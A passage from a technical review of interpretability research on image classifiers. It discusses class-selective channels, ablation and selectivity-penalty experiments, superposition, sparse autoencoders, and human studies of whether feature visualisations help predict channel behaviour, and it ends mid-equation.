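In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) identified two limits of these experiments, one of which is redundancy. Suppose that units A and B each have an activation of 1 for images with beds and 0 for all others, and that the network answers "bedroom" whenever A + B is above 0.5. If a researcher removes either unit, the sum for an image with a bed is 1, which is still above 0.5, so no answer changes. Removing both would make the network miss every bedroom, but testing one unit at a time would make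 each look useless.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a study by Amjad and colleagues that confirmed the 2018 result for single units. But when they removed units cumulatively, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial.

Training can also make a layer more redundant. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout on conv5, setting a random half of the channels to zero at each training step. Removing one channel from the trained network then reduced accuracy on any single class much less than it did without dropout. Morcos and colleagues had pointed out that a network could become robust to dropout by copying information into several units.

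Ablation is also limited because it tests a finished network, whose remaining weights developed while the unit was present. A drop in accuracy shows that this network relied on the unit, but another network might have learned to do equally well without any selective units. Even if accuracy does not drop, the unit could have been useful earlier in training.

### Penalising selectivity during training

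Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed what the network learns. They added a term for class selectivity to the training loss:

$$
\text{loss}=-\sum_{c}y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI},\qquad
\mu_{SI}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l}SI_u
$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where *y*<sub>c</sub> is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*<sub>c</sub> is the predicted probability. *SI*<sub>u</sub> is the class-mean index of channel *u*, *U*<sub>l</sub> is the number of channels in layer *l*, and *L* is the number of convolutional layers. Averaging within each layer first prevents the deeper layers, which have more channels, from dominating. The output layer is excluded because it has to be class-selective.

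A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, lowering the mean index from 0.35 to 0.25 reduces the selectivity term of the loss by 0.1, so training will favour this change unless it increases the classification loss by more than 0.1.

They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a VGG16-type network on CIFAR-10, with 20 copies of each network at each setting.

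| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6 times | rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | 3 times | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | 2.5 times | no change |
| ResNet20 | about 20 times | falls by about 2 points |
| VGG16-type | 5 times | falls by 0.5 points |
| VGG16-type | 10 times | falls by about 1 point |

In ResNet18, the mean class selectivity index fell from 0.35 to about 0.10 before accuracy dropped below its original level. Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the weakest setting Leavitt and Morcos tried, and with α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. They concluded that class selectivity in individual channels is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

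A low index doesn't prove that a channel has lost information about classes. Suppose a channel has a mean activation of 2 for one class and 0 for all others, so its index is 1. If training adds 10 to every activation, the means become 12 and 10 and the index falls to 2/22, or about 0.09. The channel distinguishes the class as well as before, and the next layer can subtract the 10. Leavitt and Morcos found that selectivity also fell on a second measure, but this rules out such a shift only if adding a constant to every activation doesn't change that measure.

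They did check whether the network could evade the penalty in another way, by spreading its selectivity over several channels. For each layer, they calculated the highest selectivity that any weighted combination of channels could reach. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the network had not merely moved all its selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. The penalty may have made the individual channels there less selective while each layer as a whole stayed just as selective.

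### Selectivity in the first epochs of training

It is puzzling that networks learn class selectivity at all if they can do without most of it. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured the class-mean index after each one.

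Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups of layers during the first epoch. In the first three groups, it then dropped within three to five epochs and slowly levelled off, but it stayed high in the last group.

Ranadive and colleagues next silenced channels cumulatively, either in order of selectivity or at random. In the first three groups of the fully trained network, removing the most selective channels did less damage than removing random ones, but in the last group it did more. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and importance in late layers, but they had compared channels one at a time, which can miss the importance of channels that duplicate each other.

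In the first and third groups, removing selective channels did more damage early in training than later. The trend was less clear in the second group. But removing random channels did even more damage at every stage, so this experiment doesn't show that selective channels were ever the most important ones in these layers.

The stronger evidence comes from applying the selectivity penalty at different times in training. Ranadive and colleagues used α = −20, a far stronger penalty than most in the earlier study, and did not apply it to the last group of layers.

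| Penalty starts at | Final accuracy compared with no penalty |
|---|---|
| epoch 0 (before any training) | much lower |
| epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 | similar |
| epoch 5 | almost the same |

Only a penalty that was active during the first epoch did lasting harm. If the researchers removed it after the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. A weak penalty (α = −1) made little difference regardless of when it started. This is compatible with the results of Leavitt and Morcos, who mostly used weaker penalties. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't improve the network.

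The strength of the penalty alone can't explain the damage, since the same penalty did almost no harm when it started at epoch 1. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate selectivity, because a strong extra term in the loss could disrupt something else the network learns in its first epoch. A penalty of similar strength on an unrelated property would help to test this.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective channels in the early layers begin as a shortcut. ResNet-50 has connections that carry activations past some of its layers, and early in training its early and late layers had very similar activations. The late layers could therefore use crude class information from the early ones almost directly. This similarity later faded, and the remaining selectivity in the early and middle layers may be a leftover. The researchers present this account as speculation and don't know why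 the early phase matters for the final result.

### Which claims survive

Morcos and colleagues' central finding, that a channel's class-mean index is a poor guide to how much overall accuracy depends on the channel, has held up for early and middle layers. Their suggestion that selectivity is harmful has held up only in a weaker form, which is that networks can learn more selectivity than they need. In one network, a moderate reduction in selectivity improved accuracy. But many additions to the training loss improve accuracy on new images, so this improvement alone doesn't show that the selective channels were harmful.

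Zhou and colleagues are right in their reply that removing one channel can badly reduce accuracy on a few classes. Their stronger claim that highly selective units are crucial for recognising specific classes is true of some units but not of selective units in general, given a correlation of only −0.22.

None of this shows that studying what single channels respond to is a mistake. The bed channel responds to an object that appears in several scene classes, so its index for any one class could be modest even if it detected beds very well. Leavitt and Morcos recommend testing whether the network relies on channels selective for a feature, such as curves, by ablating those channels and measuring accuracy on images that contain the feature. If the network relies on them, accuracy should fall further the more selective the ablated channel is.

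### Recent causal tests

More recent studies mostly remove groups of channels and measure the effect on one class. Prince and colleagues found that silencing category-selective units in networks trained without labels caused separate recognition deficits for different categories. Selective units can therefore matter for recognizing their own category even without training on category labels.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) chose channels by their contribution to the output instead of their activation. In its simplest form, a unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the output score changes with that activation. A unit with an activation of 5 and a rate of 0.1 contributes 0.5, while one with an activation of 2 and a rate of −1 contributes −2. A ranking by activation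 would not show that the second unit lowers the score.

They computed the contributions of ResNet-50's channels for 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using a version of this measure in which the contributions add up to the output. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. Removing about 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with the "black widow" class, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only selected channels, the network could still recognise black widows but little else.

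Across all 1,000 classes, it took fewer removals to eliminate a class when channels were chosen by contribution rather than by activation. This is unsurprising, because contribution already includes an estimate of the effect on the output, but it supports the distinction between what activates a channel and what the network does with it. Removal also became much more effective from the seventh block of layers onwards, which suggests that class information is easier to isolate in deeper layers.

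In the last block, mean activation for a class can be enough to find class-selective channels. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for making a trained network forget a class. In a ResNet-18, the method ranks the 512 channels of the last block by their mean activation for images of that class. It weakens the weights into and out of the top-ranked channels, then ranks the channels again and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. Although the ranking doesn't compare the class with any others, the highest-ranked channels were strongly class-selective.

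On CIFAR-10, accuracy for the chosen class fell to 0%. Accuracy for the other nine classes was 95.59%, compared with 95.60% for networks trained from scratch without the chosen class. Five images of that class were enough to get almost the same result. This is good evidence that selective channels in the last block carry much of the information the network uses to classify images.

However, Muizz and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the activations just before the output layer, and it could still pick out the forgotten class, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.98. A few steps of further training on a handful of images also restored much of the network's original ability to recognise the class. A new linear classifier might do well even on a network that had never seen the class, since features learned from other classes are often useful. An accuracy of 0% after ablation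 therefore shows that the existing output layer can no longer recognise the class, but the remaining activations may still distinguish it.

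## Comparing single filters with combinations of filters

After Muizz and colleagues weakened the channels that were most active for a class, a linear classifier could still identify the class from the remaining activations. Such a classifier uses a direction, which is a weighted combination of the layer's units. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. If other directions match recognisable things better than single units do, describing a network filter by filter may be the wrong approach.

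### Random directions and rotated layers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with randomly weighted combinations of units. For each, they collected the images that gave the highest values, using handwritten digits for one network and ImageNet photographs for AlexNet. The images for random combinations seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. With the digits, one unit responded most strongly to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random combination to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the information lies in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual units.

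They judged this by eye, looking only at the top images. Similar images tend to produce similar activations throughout a deep layer, so the images with the highest values along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Their resemblance doesn't show that the direction separates what they have in common from everything else.

Bau and colleagues tested the claim that all directions are equally interpretable with Network Dissection, which compares a channel's strong activations with labelled concepts across a dataset. They took the 256 conv5 channels of an AlexNet trained on scenes and rotated them at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256. Rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it. The number of different concepts matched by the axes fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if the claim were true. Partial rotations caused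 smaller losses.

In the extended version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of concepts fell in both. When they retrained the fully connected layers of the scene network, its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original channels and to 51.7% with rotated ones, so the later layers could use either about equally well.

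One of their examples helps explain why the two groups disagreed. The top images for one rotated axis consistently showed heads, but across the whole dataset the axis matched heads less well than the best single channel did. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top images, which would not have revealed this difference.

The rotation experiment is the stronger evidence, and it shows that the channels in this layer are more interpretable than random directions. But a random direction mixes hundreds of channels, so this is a weak test. Carefully chosen directions could still be more interpretable than single channels.

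### Three features in two units

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives the standard example of a unit that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to the paper, the network more likely uses the same unit to represent both than detects some subtle visual feature they share. Nguyen and colleagues found an fc6 unit whose synthetic image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub, regardless of where the optimisation started. *ESSI* (2026) describes hidden units as usually polysemantic and easily interpreted ones as the exception.

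The main proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions. An essay by Anthropic distinguishes this from composition, in which a network might represent a red circle with one unit for red and another for circles. Several units are active in both cases, but under composition each unit still has one meaning.

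Suppose that a layer has two units and must represent cats, car fronts and lamps. A cat produces the activations (1, 0), a car front (0.6, 0.8) and a lamp (0, 1). The next layer can recover all three features with these formulas, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two activations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{cat}&=\max(0,\;u_1-0.75\,u_2)\\
\text{car front}&=\max(0,\;2.5\,(u_1+u_2-1))\\
\text{lamp}&=\max(0,\;u_2-1.33\,u_1)
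\end{aligned}
$$

| Image shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat | Car front | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a car front | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a cat and a lamp | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 |

The rectifier, written here as max(0, …), makes this possible by removing the negative values that the overlap would otherwise produce. The last row shows that if a cat and a lamp appear together and their activations add up, the next layer responds as it would to a car front. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

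The example also shows a problem with treating directions as features. Doubling the cat's activations to (2, 0) gives 2 for "cat" but also 2.5 for "car front". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues more generally that scaling a layer's activations in a nonlinear network can switch later units on or off. A direction may therefore have a clear meaning only over a limited range of strengths.

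### Why one class stands out and the rest looks like noise

In real photographs, some cats are clear and others are half hidden. If the strength of each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, unit 1's activation ranges from 0 to 1 for cats and from 0 to 0.6 for car fronts. Every image above 0.6 shows a cat, so the top nine photographs would make unit 1 look like a cat detector, but only 40% of the cats are above 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 includes 70% of the cats but also 50% of the car fronts. Precision then falls to 58% if cats and car fronts are equally common, and to 12% if car fronts are ten times as common as cats.

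A real unit could take part in dozens of features. If images were ranked by how strongly they activated the unit, those containing the feature with the largest weight would fill the top ranks, and those containing the others would appear further down in an apparently random mixture. This matches the monarch units that Gale and colleagues studied in AlexNet, whose top images were almost all monarchs but whose recall was low at 95% precision. A unit that detected orange and black patterns could behave similarly, so superposition is not the only possible cause.

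In the example, the direction *u*₁ − 0.75*u*₂ separates cats from car fronts, which neither unit does by itself. Its value equals the strength of the feature for every cat and is never positive for a car front or a lamp alone.

### How many filters a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much combining channels helps. They pointed out that a layer usually has far fewer channels than a network needs concepts to interpret a complex scene. They used the labelled images from Network Dissection and, for most of their tests, an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept, the procedure was:

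1. Mark the positions where each channel's activation is in its top 0.5%.
2. Learn one weight per channel, so that the weighted sum of these marks predicts which pixels show the concept.
3. Choose the single channel that best matches the concept on the training images.
4. Compare the combination with that channel on other images.

They also trained classifiers to detect whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image, using each channel's average activation. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel.

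| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Judge whether the concept is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

These shares are less impressive than they look, because a combination can match the best channel by giving the others zero weight. It should do worse than that channel only when training goes wrong, and Fong and Vedaldi traced most failures to concepts with few training images or to very small objects. The size of the improvement is more informative. Combining channels improved scores two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them.

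Fong and Vedaldi tested how many conv5 channels a concept needs by keeping only those with the largest weights and retraining. For marking pixels, performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For judging whether a concept was present, scenes needed about 15 channels, and performance on most other categories levelled off by 50. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) used the 16-channel version as a baseline for objects. The channel counts are only rough estimates of how widely the network spreads a concept. Scores for materials and parts fell when more channels were included, which Fong and Vedaldi attributed to unstable training, so the peak at 8 may reflect the training more than the network.

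Single channels still carried useful information. For 82% of the concepts in conv5, the channels' individual scores correlated significantly with their weights in the combination. But many channels were useful for several concepts. Channel 66 in conv5, for example, seemed to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

So even when a channel matches a concept better than any other channel does, a different concept may describe that channel better. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe this mismatch mathematically for sparse autoencoders. They treat concepts as sets of data points and derive conditions under which one unit can represent a concept and others under which several units are needed.

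The learned weights also placed related concepts near each other. The closest concept to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. Adding "blue" to "grass" and subtracting "green" gave a direction closest to "sky", but the similarity was only 0.17. The main limitation is that labels guided the search, so the weights show that a layer contains enough information to find dogs, but the network might not use the learned direction.

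### Finding directions without labels

Other methods look for directions using only the activations. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) compared several of them on an early, 256-channel layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. It scored each direction by the similarity of its top five images, as measured by another network.

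The best method was K-means, which sorts activation lists into groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction. Its 256 directions scored higher than the 256 channels. K-means also scored higher than a sparse autoencoder, averaging −0.0159 compared with the autoencoder's best average of −0.0188 (in arbitrary units, where higher is better). Its advantage over single channels was largest when similarity was measured by colour and smaller when it was measured by object category.

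The score probably favours K-means, since a direction that points to a group of similar images is likely to have similar top images. However, the K-means directions also did better in a harder test that used images with less extreme activations. The automatic score agreed moderately well with people's judgements in early layers but less well in later ones. Klindt and colleagues therefore restricted the main comparison to an early layer, so it provides little evidence about deep filters.

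More recent studies mostly use sparse autoencoders. In a convolutional layer, the autoencoder's input *x* is usually the list of all channels' activations at one position. One common version computes a few active features *z* and a reconstruction of the input:

$$
z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b
$$

where TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature. Other versions omit TopK and add a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations.

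Suppose such an autoencoder has learned the three directions in the example above. It could describe a car front, (0.6, 0.8), as 1 × car front or as 0.6 × cat + 0.8 × lamp. The penalty favours the first description, because its activations add up to 1 instead of 1.4. For an image of a cat and a lamp, however, the penalty would favour the wrong description, because 1.25 × car front + 0.25 × cat gives the same filter activations as 1 × cat + 1 × lamp but adds up to 1.5 instead of 2. Sparsity therefore helps to separate overlapping features, but it doesn't guarantee the correct description.

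### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, has a well-studied family of channels that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations have no channel. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as input channels. She then showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some autoencoder features closely matched the known curve channels, while others responded to the missing orientations.

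The layer also has a channel, number 359, that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and the maximum activations of the single-curve features rose. This supports the idea that the channel combines two features, though a stronger penalty might also split a feature that the network treats as one.

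Curves are a good test case because researchers can draw them at any orientation and measure the response, so the evidence doesn't depend on the few photographs that activate a feature most strongly. Gorton also sampled photographs from ten ranges of activation for each feature. But she presented the results as examples and did not measure how often autoencoder features are clearer than channels. Her examples also come from early layers, where the features are much simpler than faces or dogs.

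### Later layers and other convolutional networks

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on five middle layers of the same network. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as input channels and kept 32 features active for each input. It learned from about a billion activation vectors, taken from the ten positions in each image with the strongest overall activations. Bozoukov found features for animals facing left or right, for parts of animals and, in the last two layers, for particular breeds of dog. Features of the same kind tended to depend on filters of the same size. These are also selected examples, and Bozoukov doesn't measure whether the features are clearer than the original channels.

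In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) tested whether changing a feature changes the network's answers. Flovik fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and applied the autoencoder to its final layer of averaged channels. Each class had one dominant feature. Flovik then weakened the output weights in proportion to how much each channel contributed to the "church" feature. Accuracy on churches fell to almost zero, with little effect on the other classes. However, Muizz and colleagues showed that plain channels can give a similar result.

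A more informative example was a feature shared between classes, which responded to towers, including church towers and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, perhaps because the network could also recognise churches by features such as stained glass. The feature's top images would not have shown which class depended on it.

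*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared features with plain channels more directly. The researchers trained a convolutional network to classify microscope images of nerve cells as healthy or as one of three genetic forms of Parkinson's disease, then trained autoencoders of several sizes on a layer with 512 channels.

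| Description of the layer | Features in use | Active at once | Variation not reconstructed | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 512 | – | – | 90.3% |
| 4,096 features, weak penalty | 3,850 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 features, medium penalty | 3,970 | 7.6 | 40% | 89.5–89.9% |
| 4,096 features, strong penalty | 3,866 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.2% |

Some of the original channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two different structures inside cells, while autoencoder features picked out single structures such as the nuclear envelope. Park and colleagues also found significantly more class-specific features than class-specific channels. However, the autoencoder had more than seven times as many active features as the layer had channels, so a raw count would favour it. The researchers used the strong penalty for this analysis, so the features left out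 72% of the variation in the layer. The accuracy shows that the features kept most of what is needed to tell four classes apart, but the missing variation could include much else that the channels represent.

### How interpretable the features are

In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset. All three networks were vision transformers, so the results may not carry over to convolutional networks. The test of a feature had four steps:

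1. Divide images that strongly activate the feature into 4×4 grids, and have a model write a caption for each patch.
2. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of these images, and ask it what the feature responds to.
3. Using this explanation and new captions, have the model predict the feature's activation in each patch of five other strongly activating images and five random ones.
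4. Correlate the predictions with the actual activations.

The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every autoencoder reconstructed at least 89% of the variation in its network's activations. One reconstructed 95% but scored only 0.02, so accurate reconstruction is no evidence that people can understand the features. Other common quality measures didn't correlate strongly with this score either. The autoencoders with the fewest active features also tended to contain features with very similar directions, contrary to the usual theory that a good autoencoder is sparse and has well-separated directions.

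Low scores don't necessarily mean the features are meaningless. A caption can omit the texture that activates a feature, and the grid can cut an object into pieces. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method with 16 people, but on only two features, "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, the people's scores correlated with the model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Some of the autoencoders were hardly sparse, with about half of their features active at once. The main comparison is between autoencoders, so we can't tell from it whether their features are clearer than the networks' own units.

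### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

All these methods group units by when they are active. Melander and colleagues, whose ablation results appear in the previous section, instead grouped ResNet-50's channels by their contributions to the output. They called these groups modes and learned three times as many modes as channels in each layer they analysed.

A channel can have the same activation for a dog and a car but raise the correct class's score in one case and lower it in the other. An autoencoder trained on activations can't use this difference. Melander and colleagues kept only the positive contributions for the main analysis of modes.

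The modes reconstructed contributions about as well as activations, accounting for 85% and 84% of the variation on average. Contribution modes correlated more strongly with the classes than activation modes did, especially in the middle layers. They also correlated more strongly with the classes than single channels did. Modes learned from different random starting points were very similar.

The comparison favours contributions, however. Melander and colleagues never gave the autoencoder class labels, but they calculated each contribution to the network's highest-scoring class, which is the correct class when the network is right. The contributions therefore already include information from the layers above. A mode's correlation with "violin" may show how later layers use a group of channels, rather than how clearly the channels represent violins.

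The images fit this interpretation. Melander and colleagues examined two modes in the seventh block that correlated strongly with violins, and highlighted the parts of photographs that contributed through them. These parts included shiny wood and hands, which also stood out in photographs from other classes. The modes seem to represent clues that help the network recognise a violin, but neither is necessarily a violin detector.

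## Testing whether the images help people predict a filter's behaviour

Whether researchers study single channels or combinations of them, the interpretation usually comes from someone who looks at a set of images and names what they share. That person can feel sure of the answer and still be wrong. Prediction is a better test. If an image explains a channel, people who have seen it should be better at guessing how the channel will respond to new photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation in this way:

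$$
\text{utility}=P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanation})-P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanation})
$$

People can often predict a filter's behaviour well without the images, so their accuracy without the images is subtracted from their accuracy with them. If they are right 80% of the time with the images and 75% without them, the images have improved their accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

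### Naming what the synthetic images show

Gale and colleagues tested whether different people see the same object in a unit's synthetic images, a more basic question than whether the images help people predict the unit's behaviour. They used the Plug & Play generator described earlier to make 100 images for each of 3,299 units in AlexNet, counting each conv5 channel as one unit, and arranged each set in a 10×10 panel. Five or six volunteers per panel said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it.

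| Layer | Panels | "Yes" answers | Panels where at least 80% said yes | Of these, name matched the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23% |
| fc8 (output) | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95% |

The fc8 row shows that the method can work, because each output unit has a known class and when viewers agreed on an object, they nearly always named the right one. In conv5, only 11 channels reached the 80% mark, but that is still more than chance would produce. If every conv5 panel had been equally ambiguous, with each viewer 21.7% likely to say yes, fewer than 1% of the panels would have reached 80%.

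The low figures for hidden units apply only to objects. In training, the volunteers learned to answer "no" to panels that shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, so a channel that responds to stripes or fur would fail even if every viewer recognised the pattern. In the extended Network Dissection study, people looked at regions of photographs and were free to name any kind of pattern. They could describe about three quarters of an AlexNet's conv5 channels. The two studies used different criteria, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much worse synthetic images are than photographs.

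Agreement between viewers also doesn't show that they are right about the channel. All the viewers of conv5 channel 183 saw an object, which they identified as dogs, and the photograph that activated the channel most was of a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor". It may be that only the channel's strongest activations are for dogs, or the class mean may be a poor guide to what the channel detects. A naming test can't distinguish between these explanations.

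### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict which images excite a given channel of GoogLeNet. In the standard version of the task, a participant sees nine images that strongly excite the channel on one side of the screen and nine that excite it least on the other. Two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, appear in the middle. The participant chooses the one that excites the channel more, and would be right 50% of the time by guessing.

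The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or synthetic images made with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*. Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a simple baseline.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
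| One strongest image only, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Participants were close to chance without reference images, so both kinds of image helped. Photographs helped more, and participants who saw them were more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster when they were right. The results for photographs were almost the same in both experiments, while those for synthetic images differed by 10 points.

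Channels hand-picked as interpretable were only slightly easier to predict than random ones, and the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore gives little support to critics' suspicion that published synthetic images look convincing because researchers pick the best ones. Participants' experience with convolutional networks also made no significant difference.

The task is easy because the two photographs come from opposite extremes of the ranking, and because the correct one comes from the same end as the reference photographs. If those all show dogs on grass, a participant can pick the new dog on grass without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass. Borowski and colleagues defended using natural photographs by arguing that people want to know how a network responds to natural inputs. They also wrote that they were often surprised that participants found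 the right image.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters of synthetic images claim that these images isolate the cause of an activation, which photographs can't do when two things usually occur together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task to test this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more.

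Each of five groups of 50 online workers saw a different kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also did every trial to estimate the best performance people could reach.

| Reference images | Online workers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
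| None | 60% | 62% |

By the definition above, the synthetic images had a utility of 7 points out of a possible 40. Photographs had the same utility for the online workers, so the experiment found no sign of the special causal information that synthetic images are supposed to carry.

People reached 60% without any reference images because they could often guess the important part of a photograph from the photograph alone. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast. Always choosing the copy with the square further from the centre would have been right only 49% of the time. With the reference images, people did about 4 points better than the best of these rules.

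Participants who saw synthetic images also agreed with each other less than those who saw photographs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 in the synthetic-image group and 0.33 in the photograph group. Since the two groups were equally accurate, the synthetic images may have led people to more varied guesses about the same channel.

Accuracy varied widely between channels. Participants did well on a channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black, for example, but were close to chance on many others. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

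### Larger and newer networks

These experiments used a network from 2014. Later networks might be easier to understand, for instance because they have more channels, so fewer channels would have to represent several features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, therefore repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. The study collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

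None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for all of them. Photographs also helped people more than synthetic images did in every network where the researchers tested both. The researchers didn't test synthetic images for vision transformers because they found no satisfactory way to make them.

Poor optimisation is unlikely to explain the weak results for synthetic images. The researchers found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet worked badly on other networks, so their program chose new ones for each unit and made sure that the synthetic images excited it at least as strongly as any photograph. An image can therefore excite a unit more than every photograph in ImageNet yet be less helpful for predicting its response to photographs. Synthetic images were clearly more useful for a ResNet-50 trained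 to resist adversarial changes (tiny alterations that fool a network) than for an ordinary one, though photographs were still far more useful.

The 80% accuracy depends on extreme test images. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most and least activating test photographs with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do, but in a training set of 1.28 million photographs, about 12,800 activate it more.

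This change would make for an unfair test of a very selective unit, such as a perfect monarch detector, because the photograph at rank 12,800 would show something other than a monarch. But the researchers found that activations typically tapered off smoothly, without a separate group of strong responses, so this objection probably applies to few of the units they tested. More likely, people had learned what the extreme images look like but not how the unit behaves in general.

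### Replacing the viewers with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would have cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that does the two-photograph task by using DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity trained to agree with human judgements, to compare images.

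Let *E*⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and *E*⁻ the weakly activating ones, and let *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ be the two test photographs. If *s*(*q*, *E*) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the program's estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$
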